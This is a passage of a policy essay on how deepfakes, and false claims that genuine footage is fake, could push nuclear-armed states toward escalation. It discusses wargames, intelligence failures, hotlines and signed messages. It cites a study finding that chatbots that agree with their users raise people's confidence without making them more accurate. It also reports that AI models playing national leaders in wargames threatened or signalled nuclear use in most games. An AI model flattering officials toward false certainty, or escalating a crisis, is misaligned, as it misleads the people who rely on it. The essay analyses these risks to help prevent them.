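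As the links failed, players increasingly struggled to tell deliberate deception from technical breakdown. The difference determined whether a country should answer with diplomacy or force. Some players tried social media and public addresses, but others could not be sure those messages were genuine. Intermediaries could authenticate a message, but they might take too long. The findings are preliminary, and the institute's account doesn't describe any comparison between groups. Still, the players faced something close to an unresolved claim, because they had to act before anyone could establish whether a message was authentic.

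Researchers could use an existing war game design to test how false claims of fabrication affect decisions in a crisis. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, in which experts in nuclear and cyber matters play a national security cabinet for three hours. The organisers vary features of the scenario between teams and compare the teams' decisions about nuclear weapons. They were studying cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but they could also show every team the same genuine video and tell only half of the teams that the enemy calls it fake. One limitation is that each team plays without a live opponent, so the players never see an enemy respond to their choices.

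CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes another set of games, about how AI affects a crisis between nuclear powers. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. These games did not test synthetic media either. Nor did *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study in which AI models took the place of human leaders. According to King's College London, both sides threatened or signalled nuclear use in 95% of its 21 games, although full-scale nuclear war was rare. Models can easily play thousands of games, but as War on the Rocks points out, wargames are useful partly because human players bring the habits and beliefs of their professions. Those habits would affect how a frightened officer treats a disputed video.

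Herbert Lin of Stanford University has sketched three other nuclear scenarios in writing, rather than as games with players. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists them as a Taiwan crisis, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. They show how synthetic media might contribute to nuclear escalation, but they are conjecture and can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

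*Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) defends the plausibility of such simulations by pointing to October 2022. Polina Sinovets argues that Russia used deepfakes and other disinformation that month to allege that Ukraine would detonate a radioactive "dirty bomb", in order to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. Her example concerns a government promoting a false story. A false claim of fabrication could serve the same purpose by letting a government dismiss evidence against its story.

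### Do governments need public footage?

A sceptic could reply that cabinets don't learn about attacks from posts on X. The American warning system uses sensors on the ground, in the air, at sea, in space and in computer networks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), an intelligence official says special forces now work from a shared picture that draws on dozens or even thousands of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, credits such coordination with the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in April 2026.

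Several cases support the sceptic. The US government knew who was flying over Korea in the 1950s, and in 2026 it could send its ambassador to see Netanyahu. If a government can check for itself, calling a video fake mostly affects people outside that government. The argument is strongest when a rich state is checking a large physical event, such as a missile launch or a column of tanks, and much weaker for a leaked phone call or a leader's health, which satellites can't see.

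Most governments also have far fewer ways to gather intelligence. An ally may depend on what Washington chooses to share, a parliament may get only a summary, and the public has only the video to judge from. Commercial data could narrow this gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese firm, Jing'an, said it had located more than 100 American warships by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications but found their rise concerning. A small state could buy similar services, though it would have to trust the company and the open data it uses.

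Even well-equipped governments consult public sources. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) writes that US officials checking a nuclear warning might look at social media and foreign news as well as satellite data. She adds that leaders may trust their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment. Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. A president can order a nuclear launch without consulting anyone, and the policy of launching on warning leaves him minutes to decide. Dumbacher gives no case in which a deepfake affected a nuclear decision, so this danger is also conjecture.

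Private intelligence can also be wrong. In spring 2026, a report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and a special operations analyst found the error just before the operation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One of CNN's anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately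 comment.

The strike on the school in Minab is a second example. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, investigators found that US forces had missed an analyst's note about the site and that their systems did not share information. The Americans had relevant information years before the strike, but it did not reach the people who chose the target.

There is less evidence about local commanders. The soldiers in Libreville had seen Bongo's broadcast, and NATO's planners acted on a news video, but no study has tracked how often officers act on clips that reach their phones. A captain in a besieged town might do so because he has no satellite analyst, and his family and soldiers are sending him the same videos everyone else has.

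### What more capable AI changes

Most cases so far involve a single clip, and the doubt often began with people rather than AI systems. Wider use of capable AI could change this in four ways.

If fakes were made to agree with each other, examiners would learn less from comparing separate records. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, social media users saw AI-made satellite images, fabricated strike footage and a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025). There is no evidence that one forger made them to match. Lin, in a passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), describes fake videos, synthetic intelligence feeds and invented eyewitness accounts arriving together. A set that also included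 forged documents and sensor logs remains conjecture.

Coordinated forgery can make three matching records weaker evidence than one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 alarming situations are real attacks and the rest are false alarms. A video, an intercepted order and a radar log each appear after 80% of attacks and in 5% of false alarms. If the errors in the three records are independent, all three appear after about 102 attacks and in about 0.1 false alarms, so a government that sees all three can be nearly certain of an attack. Now suppose instead that the misleading records all come from a forger who makes all three together in 5% of false alarms. The full set then appears in 40 false alarms, and the government should be only 72% sure. If it had checked only for the video, it should have been 80% sure. Finding the other two lowers its confidence because real attacks often leave at least one record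 missing, while this forger always supplies all three.

**Fabrication in real time.** In 2025 somebody imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to seek information from his counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that fake identities can now fool "the people who know the real person best". A forger who can respond live could pass tests that a recorded fake would fail, such as holding up fingers, as Netanyahu did. Genuine video calls would then be weaker proof that a leader is alive, since a faction that wanted the leader gone could call them fake. The idea of a forged leader deceiving another head of government during a military crisis remains conjecture.

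**Analysis tools that read public media.** Armed forces already use AI to sort public material. US Marines on a Pacific deployment used it to search thousands of articles, reports, images and videos, according to OODA Loop, and Recorded Future (2025) judges that parts of China's military are probably doing something similar. A fake could then reach a commander in four steps:

1. Somebody posts it.
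2. A tool reads it along with thousands of other items.
3. The tool's summary leaves out where the claim came from.
4. An officer receives the summary as intelligence.

The false report about the Chinese ship shows how the last steps can go wrong. Brittiney V (2026), a blogger retelling the CNN story in *Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, says the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn the chatbot's conclusion into a standard intelligence report. As far as is known, nobody had planted a fake. But a planted fake could end up in a report the same way, and so could many posts that wrongly call a real video AI-generated, if a tool counted them as evidence. Bradley says the US government is also preparing for AI agents that attack its data. He expects such attacks but did not say any had happened.

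People have already chosen their own AI tools to judge whether content is fake. Venezuela's minister used Gemini, and Tasnim used a screenshot from a detector. Earlier tests found that rephrasing a question can reverse a chatbot's verdict. A Princeton study quoted in Defense One (2026) found that chatbots that tend to agree with their users raised people's confidence while "bringing them no closer to the truth". An official who suspects a video is fake and asks a chatbot might become more certain without good reason.

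Governments would probably not agree on a shared AI model to judge disputed evidence. In March 2026 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, worried that a rogue developer at Anthropic could poison the company's model. Trump had already barred the federal government from using Anthropic's tools. If Washington distrusts an American company's model, Beijing is unlikely to accept that model's verdict on a disputed strike. Rival governments might instead each announce a verdict from their own official detector. This is conjecture, but they would need little new technology to do it.

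Capable AI also helps people check claims. It can translate, compare thousands of clips and find an older copy of a video faster than an analyst can, and the best general-purpose models already beat specialised detectors on still images. An examiner who finishes in one hour instead of six might settle some claims before anyone acts. The extra speed would help most with recycled footage, and least where the two sides don't trust each other's examiners.

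### Hotlines and signed messages

The United States and Russia have a hotline, but Dumbacher says that Washington and Beijing have none. David Helvey, a former senior US defence official, told the Geneva workshop that hotlines have improved since the Cold War and now include direct links for cyber and space incidents. He warned that they work only if someone with authority answers, which requires governments to choose those people and build trust beforehand.

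A hotline call helps most when neither leader gains by lying. If a forged recording appears to capture a general ordering an attack, his president can say that no such order exists, and the behaviour of the country's forces will soon support the denial. A call helps less when the caller is guilty, because a president who ordered a strike could claim that footage of it was fake as easily on a hotline as on television.

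Leaders who call each other in a crisis also need a way to prove who they are. The Institute for Security and Technology recalls that a Russian prankster posing as the UN secretary-general got through to Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president. Participants at the institute's workshop wanted cryptographic authentication for every message. The institute also promotes CATALINK, a planned network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, with a simple messaging device for each leader and a radio mesh designed to work when normal links fail. CATALINK is still a blueprint, and the institute does not report testing it in the Geneva exercise, which tested how crisis communication breaks down.

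Authentication is easier if governments exchange the keys for checking digital signatures before a crisis, so that nobody has to trust a key that first appears during one. There seems to be no public agreement to do this for leaders' recordings or military footage. Such an agreement could help a government show that a broadcast came from the other side's president, but it would not help with an intercepted call or a bystander's video, which nobody would have signed.

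### Agreed examiners and rules for officials

No two rival states appear to have named in advance an examiner whose findings on a disputed recording both would accept. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) says that India and Pakistan have no way to send each other suspected AI content or cross-check reports, and proposes a joint mechanism for handling digital crises. Nobody seems to have adopted or tested the proposal, which came two months after the fake nuclear-alert recording.

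Two governments would have to agree on laboratories, a deadline and a way to hand over original files before either knew which side the first finding would embarrass. Examiners could not help with a missile warning, which leaves only minutes to respond, but they could have examined Zelenskyy's Kupiansk video or the boat strike footage within days. A government that had promised to submit disputed files would have to hand over the evidence or break its promise if it called real footage fake. Many governments would refuse to make the promise for that reason, and others would refuse because they would not risk showing an enemy how their drones or interception systems work.

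Rules about what officials may assert are less developed. In 2023 Brookings proposed a code of conduct for governments' use of deepfakes. A 2024 report drawing on interviews with retired generals, a former intelligence chief and others (reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2024) suggests that democratic governments ask whether a deepfake would work, who would see it and whether it could harm civilians. Both proposals concern governments that make deepfakes, not officials who call real footage fake. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) finds that governments have not thoroughly explored, in national policies or multilateral forums, the escalation risks that arise when conflict spreads into areas such as information.

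The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already tells readers when a machine generated part of a report. Dumbacher would go further and have officials on national security conference calls consider only verified, unaltered data. She also suggests that presidents might have to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give analysts time to check the information behind it. A government could adopt these changes without its rivals' cooperation. It could also tell its spokesmen to say "we have not verified this" until an examiner has reported, much as the Philippine foreign ministry called the Chinese recording "unverifiable".
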